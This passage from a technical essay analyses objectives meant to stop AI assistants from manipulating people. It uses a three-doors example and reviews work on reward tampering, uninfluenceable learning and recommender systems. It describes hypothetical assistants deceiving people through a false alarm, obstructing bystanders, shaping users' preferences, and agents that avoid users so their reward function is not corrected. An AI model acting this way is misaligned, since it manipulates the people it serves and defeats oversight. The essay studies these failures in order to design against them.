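Treating beliefs as delicate also makes it easy to add an incentive for honesty. Silence, truth and lies then all score 0.503 bits, so even a tiny bonus for keeping people accurately informed makes the truth the best choice. If beliefs are treated as robust, the bonus for telling the truth instead of a lie would have to exceed 0.078 bits to outweigh the lie about Left, and 0.663 bits to outweigh the claim about mixed-up signs. A designer who also wants the assistant to get credit for opening doors could hold preferences at their default, give the simulated person correct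 beliefs, and add the same small bonus. The assistant would open Third and then tell the person about it. This combination still requires somebody to know what the correct beliefs are, but the assistant has much less to gain from a mistake.

The cut can also rule out useful help. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to share useful information, teach skills and help people make better decisions, though they describe this as an untested intuition. If beliefs and skills are treated as delicate, the objective no longer rewards the robot for improving them. Carroll and colleagues point out that for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, changing the person may be the whole purpose of the system. A strict cut suits an assistant whose main job is to change the surroundings, such as one that opens doors, carries things or writes boilerplate code, but it would remove most of a tutor's purpose.

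### Other people's minds

So far, these objectives have protected only one person's inner state. They treat everyone else as part of the environment, which the assistant may use as a means to its goal.

Suppose Third is shut and a caretaker has the key. The assistant could frighten the caretaker with a false fire alarm, so that they unlock the door and run. The path runs from the assistant's decision through the caretaker's beliefs to the door, and then to the user's options. If the user's mind is the only part treated as delicate, every step counts toward the objective, and the assistant gets the full 0.922 bits for the lie.

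The user is safer from influence that comes through other people. If the assistant persuades a friend to change the user's mind about Left, the effect passes from the environment to the user's preferences, and the objective cuts that arrow. The assistant therefore gains nothing from the user's change of mind, though it can still gain from the friend's other actions.

Experiments have already shown assistants harming bystanders, although by physical means. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants in simulated grids with a user and a bystander. The user and bystander could both reach the same goal square and stand on it at once, so neither had to lose. The researchers tried four objectives, including an estimate of the user's effective empowerment and a count of the places the user could reach. Under all four objectives, the assistant in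 one grid blocked a corridor with a box, which helped the user and cut off the bystander. In other grids, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

When the assistant maximized the empowerment of both people, it largely stopped harming the bystander, but the user obtained much less reward. Protecting people's minds from influence would not have helped with the box in the corridor, because the box changed only their surroundings. Counting everyone's empowerment may not prevent deception, however. Heitzig and Potham consider it possible that their robot would mislead people about each other, even though it counts the power of everyone involved. An assistant that works among several people therefore needs both an objective that counts the bystanders' options and a safeguard that protects their minds.

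Protecting the caretaker's mind brings back the problem with informing. If the caretaker's beliefs stay at their default, the simulated caretaker never hears the alarm, Third stays shut, and the lie scores 0.503. But the simulated caretaker never hears a polite request either, so the assistant gets no credit for asking. Giving the caretaker correct beliefs would also remove the gain from the false alarm, but it would assume that the caretaker already knows someone wants the door open, so the assistant would again gain nothing by asking.

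## Choosing and fixing the model of the person

A path-specific score depends on how the person's inner state would have developed under the default action. Nobody can observe this when the assistant does something else, so the designer has to supply a substitute. The substitute can be crude, but the action being evaluated must not affect it, even indirectly, or the assistant will again have an incentive to change the person.

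Farquhar and colleagues add that, during training, the stand-in shouldn't depend on the assistant's current policy either. A learning algorithm revises that policy many times, and if the stand-in changed with each revision, the standard proofs that the algorithm settles on a good policy would no longer apply.

### Three ways to fill in the person

They describe three kinds of stand-in. In the formulas below, the assistant decides at time $t$, when the surroundings are in state $s_t$ and the person is in state $z_t$. The stand-in for the person $n$ steps later is $\bar z_{t+n}$.

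A *policy baseline* simulates a default policy $\bar\pi$ that the designer trusts:

$$\bar z_{t+n}\sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t).$$

At each step, the simulation draws an action from $\bar\pi$, then draws the next state of the person and their surroundings given that action. After $n$ steps, it keeps the person's state and discards the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it needs a joint model of the person and the world that can accurately predict events that never happen. Errors accumulate with each step, so a forecast of someone's tastes next week is more reliable than one for next year.

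A *state baseline* replaces the simulation with a rule $\hat p$ for how people tend to develop:

$$\bar z_{t+n}\sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t).$$

This approach needs data on how people change over time, but not a model of what the assistant might do. The data are usually the weak point, because if the designer estimates the rule from people who already use persuasive assistants, the rule will include the effects of persuasion as if they were natural development.

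A *fixed state* assumes that the person stays as they are:

$$\bar z_{t+n}=z_t.$$

Fixing the model of the person at the start requires only one measurement of them, and it works when they would change little over the period the assistant plans for. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant that clears a table, but not for one that plans a child's schooling.

Farquhar and colleagues built all three in their simulated recommender system. The default policy picked articles at random, the rule made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step, and the fixed version kept users' starting preferences.

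All three models remove the assistant's incentive to change the person, even when they are inaccurate, because none of them depends on the action being evaluated. An inaccurate model still makes the assistant less helpful, because the assistant chooses actions that suit the modeled person rather than the real one.

### Earlier proposals as choices of stand-in

Several older proposals use one of these stand-ins, although most protect an agent's reward function rather than a person's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an agent that takes its instructions from a note in an envelope. If the agent must follow the note that somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't affect its instructions, but if it must follow the note that will be there in an hour, it can write the note itself. The designer can also tell it to follow the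 note that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the other note would have contained.

The old note corresponds to a fixed state, the future note to the ordinary objective, and the note from a world without the agent to a policy baseline.

Everitt and colleagues proposed a frozen preference model for the recommender that gains clicks by shaping its users' opinions. The designer trains a separate model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. Choosing posts the user would like still raises the predicted clicks, but changing the user's opinions doesn't, because the model doesn't change with them. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a fixed state.

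The training data can bring back the incentive to change the user's preferences. Suppose the model learns from long sessions in which users click on angry posts more often after seeing several others. It may then predict more clicks for an angry post that follows other angry posts, so the recommender gains by showing angry posts first. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if shown on its own. The equivalent for the three doors would be to estimate the person's weights from choices they made before they met the assistant.

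**Counterfactual reward functions.** Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose reward function a user can update. Their agent optimizes the reward function that the user would have given it if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, which serves as a policy baseline.

They illustrate it with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent visits them, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. Suppose instead that the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates the reward function, it can predict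 that the user would have corrected it under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

A policy baseline can account for expected changes, which a fixed state can't. But it gives the agent an incentive to find out what would have happened under the safe policy, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to do so. Predicting what would have happened also requires that the agent can learn how the user makes updates, and that the user makes them the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases.

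The assumption that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world fails for people, because a person's preferences constantly affect the world through what the person does. The path-specific objective drops this assumption.

**Uninfluenceable learning.** Armstrong and colleagues call a process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. They show how to turn any learning process $\rho$ into an uninfluenceable one by choosing a default policy $\pi$:

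$$P(R\mid \eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid \pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

For each possible environment $\mu$, the formula averages what $\rho$ would have inferred about the reward function $R$ from each history $h$ that the default policy could produce. The result, $\eta_\pi$, no longer depends on what the agent actually does.

They also define a weaker property, unriggability, which holds if the agent's actions can't change the expected result. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to get the opposite reward. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the switch because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Similarly, a designer can't rule out manipulation by checking that an assistant leaves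 its users' average preferences unchanged, because the assistant could push some users towards Left and others towards Right.

Uesato and colleagues proposed **decoupled approval** in 2020. The agent gets a reward for an action other than the one it takes, so an action that tampers with the reward isn't reinforced by its own tampering. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's current policy, sampled separately.

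That default has a weakness when the delicate state is a person's mind. Suppose an assistant already talks everyone it meets into caring equally about Left and Right. The stand-in is then indifferent too, so two open doors score 1 bit whether or not the assistant talks to this person. The assistant gains nothing from any single conversation, but has no reason to stop persuading people. The default also changes whenever the policy does, which conflicts with the condition for training.

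In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike instead moved recommenders between separate groups of users, so that a system that changed one group's tastes would usually not be there to benefit. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each system returns to the same group after a set number of steps, so moving the systems weakens the incentive to change tastes but doesn't remove it.

### A fixed rule is not a fixed person

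The robot in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper already seems to have a fixed model of people, because it works out how each person behaves before it chooses its own policy. This avoids the multiple equilibria that may arise when each side's behaviour depends on the other's. It also means the robot doesn't have to learn about people whose behaviour keeps changing in response to its learning.

This fixes the rule for the person's behaviour, but the robot can still change the person by changing the state that the rule takes as an input. In the menu example, a robot that raises someone's rationality from 2 to 3 by letting them sleep still gains 0.85 bits, although the rule stays the same.

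Using the default state in the rule removes this gain. If the person would have stayed tired by default, the menu scores 1.09 bits whatever the robot does about their sleep.

In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham also let people's behaviour depend on what they have seen the robot do, so if the robot has always opened Third on request, people learn to ask. A designer can check for this problem by listing all the rule's inputs and asking whether the assistant's next action could change any of them.

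Fixing the rule doesn't make it accurate. In the 2025 version, people expect the robot to take the worst action that it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that someone's goal-based power sets a minimum on how much an observer could learn about their goal by watching what happens. If the calculation uses a model of the person, the minimum holds for the modelled person, and for the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

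### When the person changes

People also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the designer has to decide whether to update the model. Farquhar and colleagues' text suggests storing the person's initial state, but their formula for a fixed state uses the state at the time of each decision, which would include such changes.

Suppose the person's weights drift from 8:1:1 to 4:1:1 over a year. Suppose also that they would have drifted to 6:1:1 without the assistant, perhaps because a friend kept recommending the other doors. The designer then has three possible models, which give these values of effective empowerment in bits:

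| Model of the person | Weights | Left and Right open | All three open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | 8:1:1 | 0.503 | 0.922 |
| Original, developed under the default | 6:1:1 | 0.592 | 1.061 |
| Refreshed to match the person now | 4:1:1 | 0.722 | 1.252 |

The assistant opens Third under all three models if there is no penalty for doing so. The gain ranges from 0.419 bits under the original model to 0.530 bits under the refreshed one, so with a penalty of half a bit, only an assistant with the refreshed model would open it.

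A stale model can do more damage when somebody develops a new interest. For example, a person with no interest in what lies behind Third might have weights of 8:1:0. If Third leads to a studio and they take up painting, their weights might become 8:1:4. Under the original model, opening Third leaves the score at 0.503 bits, so the assistant has no reason to open it, even though the person would now choose that door nearly a third of the time. Under a refreshed model, opening Third raises the score to 1.239 bits.

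Refreshing the model solves this, but the refreshed model also includes every change the assistant has caused in the person so far. In the first example, the assistant caused the drift from 6 to 4, and the refreshed model does not distinguish it from the drift from 8 to 6. If small side effects keep lowering the weight on Left, to 2 and then to 1, the score with two doors rises to 0.918 bits and then to 1 bit. The assistant didn't aim for this, but anyone who judges it by its refreshed score will think it is improving. A company that used this score to choose between versions of an assistant would favour the ones with the largest side effects.

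The timing of the updates matters too. Suppose the designer scores each day with a copy of the person made the evening before, and the assistant maximizes its total score over several days. On the first day, it can either open Third or persuade the person to care equally about Left and Right. Opening Third gives 0.922 bits every day. Persuasion gives only 0.503 bits on the first day, because the copy predates the conversation, but 1 bit on every later day. Opening Third therefore gives the higher total over six days (5.53 bits against 5.50), but persuasion does over seven (6.50 bits against 6.45).

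The delay therefore only postpones the reward for persuasion. To remove that reward, the designer has to score all the later consequences of a decision with the copy from the time of that decision. A later decision can use a newer copy. Farquhar and colleagues' formulas work this way, since $\bar z_{t+n}$ depends on $z_t$ however large $n$ is.

Even then, the assistant's objective changes each day, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for those changes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study the same problem in agents that judge the future by their current reward function. An agent that foresees a change to its reward function has a reason to prevent it, because its later self would otherwise work towards something else. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An assistant that planned this way might keep people away from anything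 that could change their minds.

The alternative agent plans as if it will always have its current reward function. It doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Farquhar and colleagues' objective has the same effect, provided that the assistant's simulated later decisions also respond to the default person rather than the real one. This approach wastes some work. The agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them to make room for diamonds, and an assistant may start projects that the person wants now but won't want later.

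A designer could also update the model gradually. Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar for a robot that learns about people's goals, where the rates of learning and unlearning determine how far it moves from pure empowerment towards ordinary assistance. Slow updating reduces the effect of passing moods, but if the assistant's score depends on later versions of the model, the assistant still gains by influencing them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

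The original model is good enough for an assistant that works with someone for an afternoon. Over several years, refreshing the model before each decision seems better, because a model that ignores a person's growth becomes less and less useful. The designer should still keep the original, because the refreshed model alone doesn't show how much the person has changed.

### Who chooses the default

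A policy baseline protects people by comparing the assistant's influence on them with that of a default policy, so it doesn't protect them from the default's own influence. Armstrong and colleagues' construction makes learning uninfluenceable for any default policy, including a bad one, so it doesn't help with choosing the default.

Their experiments show how much can depend on it. A robot in a small grid must ask one of its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if banker is correct, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if doctor is correct, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The researchers chose walking to the mother as the default policy, so the correct career is whichever one she would name.

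In one version, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. A standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it earns 5.2 on average by its own calculation. It earns only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer. The agent with the counterfactual objective asks the mother and earns 5.0. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, the standard agent's figure of 5.2 would have been correct.

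Doing nothing is often not a neutral default for an assistant. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years would change if it stopped helping, and might learn to manage alone or give up some activities. A recommender has to show its users something, and in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation even random articles shifted users' tastes, because they grew to like whatever they saw.

A company could also choose a default that suits it, such as its existing assistant. If that assistant makes people indifferent between Left and Right, the stand-in for a new customer is indifferent too, although the customer isn't. The new assistant then passes the path test but plans as if the old product had shaped the customer's tastes.

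One remedy is to let people choose the default themselves. They would have to choose before the assistant starts work, because an assistant that could influence their choice could also influence its own score.

### A coding assistant with a model fixed in advance

The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* does rely on a human model that its training can't change. Ellis and colleagues use a language model $\hat\pi$ to estimate how predictable a programmer's next words are. Given the first $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of a finished program, they train the assistant to produce the next $i^*$ tokens, where

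$$i^*=\max\{i: -\log\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the continuation, and the threshold $\eta$ sets how unlikely a continuation may be. Suppose the threshold requires a probability of at least 0.8, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 0.88, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.53. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

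The link to empowerment is approximate. The effective empowerment of a programmer's next token is at most the token's entropy, which the negative log-probability estimates from a single sample. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence over what comes next, so the assistant might as well write it.

The human model is the assistant's base model before any training. Ellis and colleagues ran it over the whole dataset before training began, without showing it the programming problems. The method is meant for programs people have written, but in these experiments another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the programs as attempts at 4,138 competitive programming questions. The researchers kept both correct and incorrect solutions.

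They then tested the assistants on 554 new problems with Gemma playing the programmer. The programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with assistants trained by this method than with a baseline that learned from the same programs without the stopping rule. The test favours an assistant that has learned to predict Gemma, but the method also beat the baselines on success rate when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played the programmer.

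The study with 18 people provides better evidence. Each participant worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from the researchers. The looser threshold in this study allowed continuations with a probability as low as about 6%. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of those from an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, which is the 31% rise mentioned earlier. They also deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant, compared with 12.91 from the untrained one. The trained assistant's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61% of participants, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

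Because the assistant is trained on a fixed dataset, it can't learn to make programmers more predictable. The method doesn't use a path-specific objective, since it has no default policy and never estimates how the assistant affects the programmer.

The protection would weaken if a company retrained the assistant on code that people had written with its help. Programmers who accept many standard suggestions may produce more predictable code, and a new human model trained on that code would then allow longer suggestions. As with any refreshed model, each round of retraining would start from programmers the previous assistant had already influenced. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant only once, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

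## Estimating an effect that experiments cannot isolate

A path-specific score depends on what would happen if the surroundings changed as though the assistant had acted while the person changed as though it hadn't. A trial on real people usually can't produce that combination, because the assistant either acts on someone or it doesn't, so designers have to estimate the score.

*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes an experiment that would isolate the effect. The researcher withholds the treatment, records the value of the intermediate variable, and returns each subject to their earlier state. The researcher then gives the treatment while forcing the intermediate variable to its recorded value. This experiment can't be run on conversations, because nobody can return a person to the state they were in beforehand.

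### When trials are enough

Sometimes trials on two separate groups can replace the impossible experiment. Suppose the assistant acts once, and its action affects the doors and the person's weights separately. One trial shows which doors are open when the assistant acts, and the other shows how people's weights develop when it doesn't. The designer can combine the two results if the doors and the weights have no hidden common cause.

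Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this is possible. They call an effect identifiable if the results of all possible experiments determine its value. After a designer cuts some arrows in the diagram, the effect of an action on an outcome is not identifiable if there is another variable $W$ with all of these:

- an uncut path from the action to $W$
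- an uncut path from $W$ to the outcome
- a path from $W$ to the outcome that contains a cut arrow

A recanting witness is a variable $W$ that must take its new value along one path and its old value along another, like a witness who changes their story. If there is no recanting witness, and no hidden cause affects two variables at once, the effect is identifiable.

Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Experiments can't determine how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia is the witness, because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in their diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

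Farquhar and colleagues appear to have reversed the condition. They write that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable, but then give the robust state after one step, $S_1$, as an example of one. That example supports their conclusion only under the original condition, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also states.

In the door example, $S_1$ is the set of doors open after the assistant's first action. It affects what the person can do next, and the objective counts this path. It also affects what the person will want next, because people react to what they see behind an open door, but the objective excludes this path. The calculation must therefore treat Third as open when determining the person's options and as shut when determining their preferences.

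Even the one-step result rests on an assumption that experiments can't test. Robins and Richardson imagine a substance in the body that lowers blood pressure unless nicotine blocks it, and damages arteries only in the presence of other chemicals in smoke. It would affect both blood pressure and the risk of heart attack only in people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Experiments with ordinary cigarettes would never reveal this, and the standard formula would give the wrong answer for nicotine-free ones.

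### Two explanations of the same trial

Suppose a caretaker sometimes opens Third anyway. In trials, Third is open on two days in three if the assistant tries to open it, and on one day in three if it doesn't. The doors then stay as they are overnight. Anyone who has seen behind Third loses interest in it, so by the next day their weights go from 8:1:1 to 8:1:0.

Next-day effective empowerment, using the default weights, is 0.922 bits if Third is open but would have been shut by default. In every other case it is 0.503 bits. If $p$ is the probability of the first case, the score for trying is $0.503+0.419p$. The trials don't determine $p$, as these two explanations show:

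| What happens to Third | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open either way | 1/3 | 0 |
| Open only if the assistant tries | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Open only if it doesn't try | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shut either way | 1/3 | 0 |
| Score for trying | 0.643 | 0.782 |

In the second explanation, the assistant sometimes gets in the caretaker's way. Both explanations predict the same result for every trial, because no trial shows the same day with and without the assistant. The numbers follow a pair of models from Avin and colleagues' proof.

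The difference can change what the assistant should do. Doing nothing scores 0.503 bits, so if trying carries a 0.2-bit penalty, trying is worthwhile only under the second explanation. The ambiguity disappears if Third always opens when the assistant tries and never opens otherwise, because $p$ is then 1.

### What assumptions and simulators add

In a simulator, the designer can reset a person to an earlier state and run both actions with the same random numbers. This gives an exact score for the simulated person, but the simulator's author has chosen one of the explanations that fit the trial data, perhaps without noticing. Two simulators could match all the trial data and still give different scores, 0.643 and 0.782.

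A designer could instead assume that what happens to Third with the assistant is independent of what would have happened without it. Then $p=\tfrac23\times\tfrac23=\tfrac49$, and the score is 0.689 bits. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, consider such independence biologically unlikely, because someone's state under one treatment usually helps to predict their state under another. Independence is also doubtful for doors, since a rusty hinge would hinder both the assistant and the caretaker.

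Robins and Richardson compare independence with the opposite assumption, that one value completely determines the other. The two assumptions lead to different formulas, and no data on the original variables can show which is right. Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either assumption just to get an answer.

Miles and colleagues also discuss two milder conditions. One is monotonicity, which here means the assistant never causes Third to be shut when it would otherwise have been open. This rules out the second explanation and gives 0.643 bits. The other is that the witness and the protected variable do not interact in their effect on the outcome. This condition fails here because an open third door adds to the score only if the person has any interest in it.

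Without any of these assumptions, a designer can calculate bounds. The two trial results imply that $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the score is between 0.643 and 0.782 bits. The designer could have the assistant act only when the lower bound exceeds the score for doing nothing by more than the penalty for acting. The assistant would then try to open Third if the penalty were 0.1 bits, but not if it were 0.2.

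The designer could also draw the default person at random from people who received the default action. Robins and Richardson point out that this measures a different quantity, though some statisticians have given both quantities the same name. The policy baseline, which simulates a trusted default policy, also makes this random draw if the designer uses fresh random numbers for the default. It then gives 0.689 bits here under either explanation. Even if this is the wrong number, the assistant has no incentive to change the person.

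Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) studies an effect of this kind, in which the witness keeps one value throughout. A score for the assistant based on this effect would exclude what it says to the person but include how the person reacts to the doors. Designers could estimate that score from trials under suitable assumptions, but the assistant would again get credit for a persuasive poster. They have to choose between an objective that is easier to estimate and one that excludes indirect persuasion.

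Splitting the action can help when its parts work separately. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) describes a treatment with one component that affects the outcome directly and another that works only through the intermediate variable. If an assistant opens doors and also talks, a trial could compare four groups that get neither, only the open door, only the talk, or both. This would isolate the effect of the talk, but not the effect of the open door on the person's preferences, because the open door also changes their options.

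### The sword and the mace

A separate problem arises when a system learns its model of the person from data. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates this with a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players to maximize their spending. If it matches a beginner with a skilled player who carries an expensive weapon, the beginner loses, attributes the opponent's win to the weapon, and buys one.

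To remove this incentive, the designer has the AI predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. Suppose the AI can give the opponent either a plain longsword or a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the beginner that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes the ranking. From the original ranking, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

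If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, watching the mace in use makes the beginner rank maces higher and also teaches them how to fight with one. The AI has data on players who saw a longsword and kept their original ranking, and on players who saw a mace and changed both their ranking and their skills. But it has to predict the purchases of a player who learned to use a mace and kept the original ranking, and its data include no such player.

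Two models fit these data equally well. In one, players buy the mace because they rank it higher, so restoring the original ranking removes the predicted purchase. In the other, they buy it because they know how to use it, so restoring the ranking doesn't change the predicted purchase, and the AI keeps showing them the mace. The second model treats skill as a cause when it is a proxy, a variable that predicts purchases only because it changes along with the ranking.

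A few examples of the missing combination may not be enough. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who learns about the mace, doesn't change their ranking, and buys it because it looks good. If the artist is the only example in the data, the AI would base its treatment of every player on that one person.

An effect can be impossible to identify from ordinary data even when there is no recanting witness. Identification usually requires that values which occur separately also occur together, and here they don't.

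### When help and influence arrive together

Suppose the door Third is open but has a stiff latch, and anyone who can't work the latch ignores the door. The assistant can repair the latch or give the person a tour that teaches them to work it. The tour is so charming that they also come to like all three doors equally. The designer treats skill as robust and preferences as delicate.

The repair and the tour should each score 0.922 bits, because each makes a third door usable and the score keeps the original weights of 8:1:1. But in the data, everyone who can work the latch also chooses evenly among the doors. A model that attributes the even choices to skill still scores the repair at 0.922 bits, but scores the tour at 1.585. The assistant therefore prefers the tour, and all of the extra 0.663 bits come from the change in preferences that the objective was supposed to exclude.

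The designer's diagram still passes the path test, since the only path to the score runs through skill, and the assistant is allowed to use that path. But in the learned model, part of the effect of preferences is wrongly counted as an effect of skill. Many kinds of real help carry the same risk. For example, a tutor who explains a subject well usually also makes it more appealing.

Measurement error makes this worse. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states, such as beliefs, as a limit of their method. Suppose the tour changes only half the people who take it, and a survey of their preferences is wrong one time in five. Then one in five of the tour-takers recorded as unchanged has actually changed. When the designer enters "no change" for someone who took the tour, an accurate statistical model predicts a mixture of old and new behaviour, with probabilities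 of 0.707, 0.147 and 0.147 for the three doors. The tour then scores 1.166 bits instead of 0.922. More data from the same survey wouldn't fix this, because the record of who took the tour contains information about preferences that is missing from the survey.

### Replies to the objection

Koen Holtman, who had developed a similar construction, replied in the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives* with a case where such a construction does suppress manipulation. A recommender plans five posts to show in order, and the user leaves as soon as they decline one. They click on a cat post with probability 50%. They click on a first panda post with probability only 40%, but that click changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click on every later panda post.

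Five panda posts average $5\times0.4=2$ clicks, while five cat posts average about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. A recommender that holds the user's opinion fixed uses a 40% chance for every panda post, which gives about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

The example shows that the construction works if the model is right. But Holtman assumes that the recommender can accurately predict how a user with unchanged opinions would respond to the later panda posts. In practice, everyone who reaches the second panda post has already clicked on the first, so the data don't show how someone with unchanged opinions would respond to the second. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that the 40% figure still applies.

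Holtman has doubts of his own about applying the method to real recommenders. One person's clicks reveal too little to reconstruct their original opinions, so a designer would have to pool data from many users, perhaps by grouping them by interest. It is then hard to separate the opinions people started with from those they formed after seeing the recommendations. Training on one post per user would avoid this problem, but Holtman expects the lack of data to make recommendations much worse.

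For the game, Holtman suggests also holding the player's knowledge at its original value. In the latch example, this would lower the tour's score to 0.503 bits and leave the repair's at 0.922, so the assistant would repair the latch. But teaching would no longer add to the score. Holtman acknowledges that protecting more and more variables would steadily weaken the system's ability to pursue its goal.

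Tom Everitt, one of the researchers who developed the incentive test, agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still change it as a side effect, especially when the variable is statistically related to the agent's utility. He and his colleagues had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties there.

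I think Armstrong is right about the latch example. The assistant chooses the tour for the extra score, which exists because the tour changes preferences, so calling the change a side effect understates the problem. But the objection is to the estimate, not the objective, so better data or a better model can resolve it.

### Checks a builder can run

The most direct check is to vary the correlated variables separately in a simulator. The builder gives simulated people every combination of skill and preferences, including the ones that never occur in the data, and compares the learned model's scores with the correct ones. For the stiff latch, before any repair, the results in bits would be:

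| Can work the latch | Weights | Correct score | Model that uses skill as a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8:1:1 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Yes | 8:1:1 | 0.922 | 1.585 |
| No | Equal | 1 | 0.503 |
| Yes | Equal | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The first and last rows match the training data, so ordinary accuracy tests would find nothing wrong. The middle rows reveal the proxy because changing only the preferences does not change the faulty model's score, although it should.

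This check depends on how realistic the simulated people are, so the builder should also look for the missing combinations among real people. A plain instruction sheet might teach people to use the latch without making Third more attractive. If people who read the sheet still go Left eight times out of ten, a model trained on their choices can no longer use skill as a stand-in for preferences. Until such data exist, the builder can count how often each combination occurs and give no credit to actions whose score depends on a rare or missing one.

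It also helps to train several models that fit the data equally well but use different inputs. If one model's estimate for the tour is 0.922 bits and another's is 1.585, the data don't determine the effect, and using the lower estimate limits what the assistant can gain from the ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because all the models may rely on the same proxy.

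For effects over several steps, the builder can vary the assumed link between what happens with the assistant and what would have happened without it. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) uses sensitivity parameters to represent departures from the usual independence assumptions. The analyst sets these parameters because the data can't determine them. In the caretaker example, the corresponding parameter is $p$. If trying to open Third carries a penalty of 0.2 bits, it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above about 0.48, which is inside the range consistent with the trials. The builder should therefore either find out more about how the caretaker and the assistant interfere with each other or have the assistant leave the door alone.

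## Testing the assistant and finding the influence that remains

A designer with a sound diagram and a good estimate still has to test how the trained assistant affects people. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on path-specific objectives in two simulations. The objectives worked as intended in both, but in one, people's tastes kept changing.

### A person in the way

In the smaller simulation, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream melts before the agent arrives and is worth little. A person stands on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

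| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, then the task ends | Reward 1, then the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent barges the person aside, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent holds the person's position fixed when it compares plans, so it calculates that the short way would still be blocked after barging. It takes the long way and earns 1.

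Farquhar and colleagues also scored the agents on a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. This reward represents what the designer cares about but would be unable to write down in harder cases.

| Agent | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

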